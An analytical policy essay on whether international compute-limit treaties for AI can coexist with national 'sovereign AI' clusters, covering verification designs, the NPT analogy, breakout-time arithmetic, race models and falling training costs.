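# Sovereign AI and Compute-Based Safety Regimes: Verified National Capability or Concentrated Access

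## What a compute-based safety regime is and what states ask for

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. To train a large model, a developer links thousands of specialised chips into a training cluster that works as one machine, and runs it for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or cluster. A compute-based safety regime is a set of rules that limits or monitors dangerous AI development by controlling chips, clusters or training runs. It usually includes a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies.

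Researchers have proposed several such regimes for adoption between states. Over the same period, dozens of governments have set out to build their own clusters and models, an effort known as sovereign AI. The two aims conflict. Inspectors can monitor ten clusters more easily than a hundred, but a state without a cluster depends on the states that have one, and may refuse to sign any agreement that makes this dependence permanent. There is disagreement over whether national clusters would defeat a compute limit or are necessary to get states to accept one.

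### Why compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale training needs a big data centre that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. Computation is easy to measure, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of chip production.

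At many steps, the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the supply of controlled nuclear goods. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) compares the chip industry with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips, so a rule limited to them would not affect ordinary computing.

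Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and tests on a finished model come late and may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. A compute threshold applies before the model exists. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using broad tests of ability to judge how outdated it has become.

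### The main designs

Most of the technical groundwork for checking a compute rule comes from Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Harmless and dangerous training runs use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so knowing where a cluster is isn't enough. In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, including its data and settings. Inspectors then take a random sample of chips and check that the transcript would have produced the snapshots. Chip-making countries account for every chip so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

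The scheme checks compliance with rules that governments choose. It would miss training runs small enough to fit on untracked hardware, and by 2023 manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. It also doesn't help once a forbidden model exists, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them undetected.

Belfield proposes two institutions to accompany the inspections. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members would refuse to supply large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not been found compliant. Chips age within months or a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile and would have a continuing reason to comply.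 Belfield thinks the agency is more likely to begin among allies of the United States, without China. Belfield expects the criticism long made of the NPT, that it divides the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. Belfield also expects complaints from large chip buyers without an effective regulatory regime of their own, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

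By far the strictest design is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every mental task, would on present methods lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the growth of AI capabilities everywhere, possibly for decades, under a coalition that the United States and China lead. They also restrict research, since better algorithms would otherwise undo the limits on hardware. These are the draft's compute thresholds:

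| What the rule covers | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |
| A training run | from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | reported in advance, approved and monitored |
| A training run | below 10²² FLOP | no oversight |
| Further training of an existing model | above 10²³ FLOP | prohibited |
| A group of linked or co-located chips | more than 16 H100-equivalents | only in declared facilities, open to inspection |

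The limits on clusters and on runs work together. An H100 is a data-centre chip from the American firm Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that pace the prohibited 10²⁴ would take about a hundred weeks, so a cluster small enough to stay undeclared is too slow to be of much use for a forbidden run.

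All these numbers are guesses, as the drafters acknowledge, and are deliberately low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. National rules have tended to use a far higher threshold. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for MIRI's ban, as the emerging standard. Under those rules, exceeding the threshold brings extra scrutiny but is not prohibited.

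The draft places substantial demands on middle powers. Any run in the monitored band needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present. The top body, the Executive Council, initially consists of those two states, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. States that don't join are not allowed to have the chips. Larger runs are allowed for purposes such as medical technology if the technical body agrees and neither council member objects.

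### What states mean by sovereign AI

There is no agreed definition of sovereign AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects. Its *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts a project if a government backs it, ties it explicitly to national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) defines AI sovereignty more broadly, as a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems, and so to keep control over them. Belli adds that most countries cannot become completely self-sufficient.

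CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. About 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day, is in the United States and China. Governments elsewhere say they want sovereign AI for reasons of security, economic growth and language. They also fear losing access. That fear has had some basis since June 2026, when a US export order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide.

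States use the term "sovereign AI" for three different demands. The most modest is to run an existing model on domestic machines so that no foreign firm can turn it off. The model is often open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. According to CNAS, running models domestically is roughly what most countries mean by sovereignty over models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, count it among the achievable forms of sovereignty.

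A larger demand is to own a training cluster. Infrastructure such as data centres and schemes for access to compute accounted for 80 per cent of new projects in the first half of 2026. One cluster in Abu Dhabi has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H100, and serves for both training and running models. The most ambitious demand is to train frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that nearly every state would fail to keep pace with the leaders. About 40 per cent of the model projects in the CNAS index do train from scratch, but all of those models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. (Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion.)

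A compute limit directly affects only the demands for a cluster and for frontier training. A cap on training runs does not restrict a state that only runs a finished model. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because chips that run models can also train them. Under MIRI's draft, a hospital network would have to keep its AI servers in a declared facility if they had computing power equivalent to more than sixteen H100s.

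A national model can lag behind the frontier and still exceed the cap. South Korea's A.X K1, which a consortium led by SK Telecom built with government support, uses 33 billion parameters for each token (a short piece of text) and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which puts its main training run at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is twice what MIRI's draft would allow anyone, and a fiftieth of the 10²⁶ at which national rules have tended to begin. How much a compute limit restricts sovereign AI therefore depends heavily on the threshold. Most national programmes could continue unaffected for now under a limit of 10²⁶, but a limit of 10²⁴ would already rule out a Korean-language model for domestic business.

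### The nuclear bargain

Nearly all these proposals draw a comparison with nuclear energy, and the most relevant part of it is the exchange of promises in the NPT. The treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties and recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III they also accept IAEA safeguards, which use accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The same article forbids parties to export nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, unless safeguards apply in the receiving state. Belfield takes the chip rule from this clause.

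Article IV contains what the non-nuclear states get in return. It affirms an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with the treaty's ban on spreading weapons, and it commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. (The nuclear-weapon states promise in addition, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.)

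The treaty does not specify how much of the fuel cycle, the series of steps that make and recycle reactor fuel, the right covers. Two of these steps, enrichment and reprocessing, are sensitive because they serve power stations but can also yield material for a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing recovers plutonium from spent fuel. Shavit notes that the centrifuges that make reactor-grade uranium can also make weapons-grade uranium if they run for longer and in a different configuration. Article IV mentions neither process. Iran and many non-aligned states read the right as covering every step, so long as inspectors have access. American officials have denied that the treaty grants any right to enrich. Governments have handled the question country by country. Japan, for example, enriches and reprocesses under inspection.

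Training clusters pose the same problem as enrichment plants because their machines can be used for both permitted and forbidden work. The AI proposals already contain the same ambiguity about rights. Scher and colleagues model their preamble on the NPT's and include a commitment to preserve "access to the benefits" of AI. A government could read that as a promise of access to finished models or as a right to the means of making them.

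### Two policies and three tests

A compute regime can respond to the demand for sovereign AI in two broad ways. Verified national capability lets a state own training clusters if it accepts inspection and limits. Concentrated access keeps advanced training in a few places and lets other states use the resulting models.

Actual proposals mix verified national capability with concentrated access. MIRI's draft leaves clusters under national control, inside declared facilities, but bans frontier training for everyone. Belfield's chip agreement lets a compliant state buy chips in large quantities, but Belfield also explores a joint project under American leadership that would move the allies' frontier training runs to shared, heavily secured sites. "Chips for Peace", a framework on the website of LawAI, a legal research institute, leans towards concentration. The United States and its allies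 would regulate their own frontier development, use control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting them, and share the benefits with states that would otherwise miss out.

One of three tests for either policy is whether violations would be detected early enough for others to act. The time available is the breakout time, which is how long a state needs to get from permitted activity to the forbidden result once it decides to do so. Existing clusters shorten it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own draft. They say a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, but they keep the chips in service to preserve the safe uses of AI.

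Another test of a regime is whether states join it. An agreement among a few states gains only the time the next developer needs to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Both estimates predate much of the current construction of national clusters.

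The remaining test is whether the agreement lasts. A halt that may have to run for decades must survive changes of government, quarrels among its sponsors and the resentment of members who feel cheated. North Korea joined the NPT and later left it with a weapons programme. Durability deserves a separate test because a policy can do well at the start and still not last. Much of the technical literature concentrates on detection, and by that measure alone, fewer clusters nearly always look better.

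### Where diplomacy stands

No treaty limits compute. In autumn 2026 governments moved closer to the general idea of international control over AI, but nothing they signed or requested would cap the compute used in a training run or require anyone to declare a cluster.

The broadest appeal came on 22 September, when the Dutch government published a joint call from leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. The signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, want mandatory testing of frontier models before release, common standards and shared incident reports. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that they also ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Those thresholds concern capabilities, and the call does not specify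 how anyone would verify them. The United States and China, which together hold nine-tenths of frontier compute, did not sign. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India, which are among the more ambitious builders of national AI.

The United States and China made a narrower arrangement in late September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House did not define an incident. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the time that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November, ahead of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said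 the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. For a compute regime, the channel is useful mainly because it gets the two governments used to contacting each other. It gives neither country a right to inspect the other's data centres, and Kratsios's remark suggests that Washington would not currently welcome a request for one.

Pressure for a wider agreement continued through November. On the 24th, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to agree within a year on a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks. On 1 December, Politico reported that EU ministers had called for a global pact on AI safety after a new warning from Anthropic. According to BriefTea's summary, *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic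 warning*, France's minister saw a strong role for Europe in shaping worldwide rules.

Less than three weeks before, the EU's leaders had met in Dublin to discuss how to make the continent less dependent on others. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president and a signatory of the September call, told them that Europe was planning seven AI "gigafactories", with about 30 billion euros for computing infrastructure to advance AI models, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). At the meeting, António Costa, the president of the European Council, stressed the need for supervision and international cooperation on AI.

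## How national clusters and cheaper training weaken a compute limit

The case against national clusters is that each new one makes a compute limit harder to enforce. It adds a place where a state could break the rules and shortens the time the state would need to do so. It may also draw the state into a race and give thieves another target. Each year, training takes fewer chips to reach the same result, which makes small clusters more dangerous but also weakens the opposite policy of withholding chips.

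### More clusters to inspect

Suppose each cluster has the same yearly chance p of a violation that inspectors miss, and that events at one cluster have no effect on the others. A cluster gets through the year without such a violation with probability 1 − p, and all n clusters do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one undetected violation is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, this comes to 5 per cent for 5 clusters and 33 per cent for 40. Over ten years, it rises to about 40 per cent for 5 clusters and 98 per cent for 40. To make the risk from 40 clusters as low as the risk from 5, inspectors would have to cut p to an eighth of 1 per cent at each one.

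The value of p is illustrative, since there is no compute treaty from which to measure it. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a flaw in a widely used chip's security features would make every cluster that uses it vulnerable at once. In the extreme case, either all clusters cheat or none do. The yearly chance of at least one violation then stays at 1 per cent however many clusters there are, but if 40 clusters exist, there are 40 violations in any year they cheat. Cheating can also spread, because a government that suspects its neighbour has more reason to cheat itself. The number of inspectors may not grow with the number of clusters either. If the staff who covered 5 clusters had to cover 40, and p rose in proportion to 8 per cent, the yearly chance of a missed violation would be 96 per cent.

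The formula also uses the same p for every cluster, although some states have much more reason to cheat than others. If 39 clusters each have a p of 0.1 per cent and one has a p of 5 per cent, the combined risk is about 9 per cent, and more than half of it comes from the single cluster. The combined risk can therefore depend more on which states get clusters than on how many do.

Any regime would start with more than five clusters. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, the research group Epoch AI was tracking 96 of the world's largest AI sites on 18 November 2026, and 76 of them were operating. At a p of 1 per cent, 76 sites give a yearly risk of 53 per cent. Another 40 would raise it to 69 per cent, a smaller increase than in the comparison of 5 clusters with 40.

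For deliberate violations by states, however, it is more useful to count governments than buildings, because one government can order every site on its territory to admit inspectors or to cheat. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that centralising compute, for example through export controls, reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. By that measure, 40 clusters in 40 countries are a large addition even if they hold few chips.

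### From permitted use to a forbidden run

A forbidden training run needs only different code and data, so breakout time is mainly how long the run takes, which is the compute it needs divided by the cluster's speed.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on paper, and about 4 × 10¹⁴ of useful work is a reasonable assumption for a long training run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s then performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and needs 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 needs 29 days. (MIRI's estimate that sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations corresponds to the chips' full rated speed. At the rate used here they would take 18 days.)

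Whether a 289-day run is long enough for inspectors to detect depends on how often they visit. If they came every 90 days, they would visit at least three times during the run. A state with 100,000 chips could start the day after a visit and finish two months before the next one.

The real time could be longer, because chips fail, first attempts go wrong, and the state needs skilled staff and a training method that works. It could be shorter if the state already has a permitted model just under the limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can take a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁶ in another 29 days.

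### Which clusters are big enough

A state would need about 32,000 H100s to perform 10²⁶ FLOP within 90 days. The Abu Dhabi cluster has about 4,000 Blackwell chips, each of which does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so the cluster would need about ten months.

The largest commercial sites are far beyond that size. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch's July 2026 count of more than 60 very large sites, running or under construction. Their combined capacity is about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 per cent of the AI compute deployed worldwide. The average is about 200,000 H100s per site, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks. China had three of the top 60.

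Shares by country are similarly lopsided. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports Epoch's estimate that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 per cent of what was new in the first half of 2026. Epoch worked mainly from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, since it relies more on weaker models. That leaves less than a fifth of the total for all other countries. (CNAS's figure of about 90 per cent for the United States and China together is for frontier compute only.)

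Liang's figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents, so 18 per cent would be about 8 million, or 250 times the number needed for a 90-day run. But these chips are spread over many countries and owners, and a government would have to gather or link tens of thousands of them for one large run.

At present, few national clusters are likely to be able to train a model at 10²⁶ FLOP within a few months, and the sites that could break such a limit fastest are mostly American. That will soon change if national clusters grow as fast as the rest of the industry. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents growing at that rate would pass 32,000 within a year.

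### Whether more teams make a more dangerous race

Inspection and breakout time concern states that break a rule. National programmes could also do harm where no rule restrains them, by giving each developer a reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses its safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success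 is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. Against this, it adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

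s = μ/(en)

as long as this is below 1. If it is not, the teams choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ and e both at 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
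|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row, but five can be safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

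The model is weaker evidence against national clusters than it first appears. In the model, n is the number of teams with a real chance of finishing first, and every team draws its capability from the same range. Most national programmes train models far behind the frontier, so they would not count towards n. The model also has no regulator, so it describes a world without a compute limit better than a world with one.

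Enmity also affects the risk. When teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends only on μ and the product of enmity (e) and the number of teams (n), so ten teams at half the enmity are exactly as dangerous as five at full enmity. A policy that admits more states but makes them less hostile could therefore leave the risk unchanged or lower it, while one that shuts states out but makes the rest more hostile could leave it unchanged or raise it. Armstrong and colleagues consider encouraging groups to merge the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. That supports voluntary joint projects between states more than it supports denying chips to states that want to continue alone.

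They find that the risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability, so inspections that let each state see how close its rivals are could make the race more dangerous. An inspectorate could limit this by reporting only whether a state has complied and keeping its performance figures confidential.

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes how politics might start an AI arms race. Frazier defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over data, compute, talent and energy. Under strong sovereignty, all of these come from domestic sources, while under weak sovereignty, trusted allies control some of them. Many countries had been content with the weak form, relying on Nvidia's chips or Chinese open-source models. Frazier thinks they are now moving towards the strong form, and that this raises the odds of an all-out arms race.

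In Frazier's account, governments that treat AI as a matter of national security channel its development through institutions with security clearance. The cost of large clusters also favours state-backed firms with ties to the military. Military uses then get most of the attention and money, and research that used to cross borders stays inside national laboratories. Other governments respond in kind, so each country's defensive measures help create the hostile environment it feared.

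Frazier's evidence consists of examples, such as France's use of the 2025 Paris AI summit to promote its own developer Mistral, and Canadian doubts about buying F-35 fighters that would need American maintenance. These show growing distrust between allies, but not that sovereign AI projects have led to larger military programmes. Some of the distrust came from denying countries access to chips. Frazier says the United States stopped being a reliable supplier with the January 2025 diffusion rule, since withdrawn, which capped the number of chips most countries could buy.

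Frazier's warning also applies unevenly to national clusters, and is most relevant to states that want to replace every foreign part of the supply chain. A cluster of imported chips under inspection is weak sovereignty in Frazier's terms, because foreigners supply the hardware and can see how the owner uses it. One of Frazier's own remedies, which looks much like verified national capability, would give states better access to technology, including advanced chips, in return for transparency and regular inspections.

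### More places to steal a model from

A thief who copies finished weights avoids a compute limit altogether, so the breakout time is the time it takes to copy the files. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 study of verification lists protecting weights from theft among the measures that need early work.

The formula for counting clusters also applies here, with p as the yearly chance of a theft at each site, but it should count only sites that hold weights worth stealing. A national cluster that trains a local-language model well behind the frontier adds little risk, while one that runs a copy of a frontier model adds a good deal more, especially if its security is weaker than the developer's.

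Concentrated access can also spread model weights. If a host country reassures its partners by putting a copy of its best model on servers in each of their capitals, it spreads the weights as widely as national training would. Remote access from a few secure sites avoids the copies but leaves the partners dependent on the host. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. That gives opponents a reason to attack the sites as well as steal from them.

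### How quickly training gets cheaper

A breakout time of 289 days assumes that the dangerous model always needs 10²⁶ FLOP, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

To get this figure, they first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

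C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. On average, k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6 a year.

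The result is very uncertain, mostly because the three families give different values of k. The first Llama family implies a fivefold fall each year, Llama 2 a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold fall. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. The table applies different rates to a cluster of 10,000 H100s and a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

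| Yearly fall in compute needed | Breakout time now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 289 days | 289 days |
| 4-fold | 289 days | 72 days | 18 days |
| 6-fold | 289 days | 48 days | 8 days |
| 20-fold | 289 days | 14 days | 17 hours |
| 50-fold | 289 days | 6 days | 3 hours |

At the central estimate, a training run that takes a cluster more than nine months today would take about a week on the same chips in two years. The minimum cluster size for completing the run in 90 days would fall from 32,000 H100s to about 5,400 after one year and 900 after two. National clusters that are too small to pose much danger now would then be large enough to do so.

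A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold at the same rate. A threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell sixfold each year would reach the training compute of South Korea's A.X K1, about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in a little over two years. It would then cover many national models that were originally below it. Those models would be no more dangerous than before, but the regulator could no longer use compute to distinguish them from dangerous ones.

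Small clusters may benefit less than the sixfold rate suggests. Ho and colleagues assume that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, but they lacked the data to test this in detail. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption and found that much of the progress appears only in large training runs. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured the effect. Even after allowing for innovations they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

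Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. For the larger training runs of 2017, the estimated advantage was about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. However, their experiments used models of under 30 million parameters, so the figures for large runs are extrapolations.

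Later writers treat this dependence on scale as established. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a new technique that improves efficiency by only 10 per cent in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

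The fact that some techniques work only at scale is reassuring about tiny hidden clusters but much less so about national ones. A state with 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, and a training run of that size is large enough to benefit from most of these techniques. Dependence on scale therefore does more to protect a rule like MIRI's, which leaves only very small clusters undeclared, than a regime that lets many states own clusters of this size.

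### What a frontier model takes to train

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). This is the clearest recent evidence of cheaper training. National rules that begin at 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover many of the year's best models.

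Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models (quoted in IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, this tenfold cut makes up for about 15 months of progress. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

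The disclosure started an argument about treaties within a day. An anonymous contributor to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, more unmonitored clusters are large enough to exploit those advances. Another contributor concluded that covert projects would be easier and that a pause could not last as long.

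A third contributor, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take a cluster of 10,000 H100s about 870 days. If newer methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three, as Nesov also guesses, it would take 289 days. These are outsiders' estimates, but the objection is a good one, because a limit depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and we can't learn that from models below the top of the range.

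The final run is also a small part of what a leading developer spends. At the assumed speed, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours, which would cost about $140 million at two dollars an hour. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money went to serving customers, and some paid for the experiments that made the efficient run possible.

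A state that had to repeat those experiments would need far more chips than a single training run takes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same labour as the leader and a tenth of the compute, a national laboratory would progress about 35 per cent as fast. Tadepalli thinks this favours rules that restrict research compute. But restricting it slows only states that have to discover the methods themselves. A state that can read about them, hire people who know them or steal them needs little more compute than the final run takes.

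Pretraining compute has also become a poorer guide to ability. Pretraining, the main phase of training, teaches a model to predict text, and developers measure its success by the model's prediction error, or "loss". Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and actions. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories pace themselves by agreed limits on loss and other measurements. By Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning. A treaty that counted only pretraining compute would have the same weakness.

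### Open weights, distillation and scattered chips

A state can download an open-weight model, whose pretraining another developer has already paid for, and improve it with further training. MIRI's draft caps such training at 10²³ FLOP, which a cluster of 10,000 H100s would exceed in about seven hours. Inspectors would have to monitor chip use more or less continuously, because an occasional visit could easily miss a job that short. A limit on new training also would not remove models that people have already downloaded.

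Distillation is another way to build on someone else's compute. A developer trains a new model on a strong model's answers, and the new model picks up some of the strong model's ability. The new model's training run does not include the operations that went into the strong model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, so their sixfold figure excludes the compute savings from distillation. A compute rule could count part of the first model's compute towards the second, but an inspector would have to know where the training data came from.

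Distillation is a particular problem for concentrated access because every answer a model gives could be used as training data. A state with generous access and a modest national cluster could train a model that it could not have trained with the cluster alone. The host could limit or monitor heavy use, but its partners would then be somewhat less confident that they could rely on the service.

Finally, a state can divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that small or medium-sized groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips. If these were H100s, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days with no speed lost to long-distance communication, or in 58 days if they lost half their speed.

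Developers with no limit to evade will probably keep using a few large data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect covert, highly distributed training runs once an agreement prohibits large ones, so they think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. They prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings.

Distributed training raises n, the number of clusters, because sites that once seemed too small to matter now need inspection. It also undermines the assumption of independence, since several states could each contribute a cluster that looks harmless by itself to a shared training run. A limit on the size of individual clusters would not prevent this unless inspectors also checked the connections between them.

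### How much time withholding chips buys

As training needs less compute, small national clusters become more dangerous, which strengthens the case for having fewer of them. States with few chips also catch up sooner. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of six each year, a state with a tenth of the necessary compute will have enough in about 15 months without expanding its cluster, and a state with a hundredth will have enough in about 31 months. If the yearly factor is four, the delays are about 20 and 40 months, and if it is twenty, they are about 9 and 18 months.

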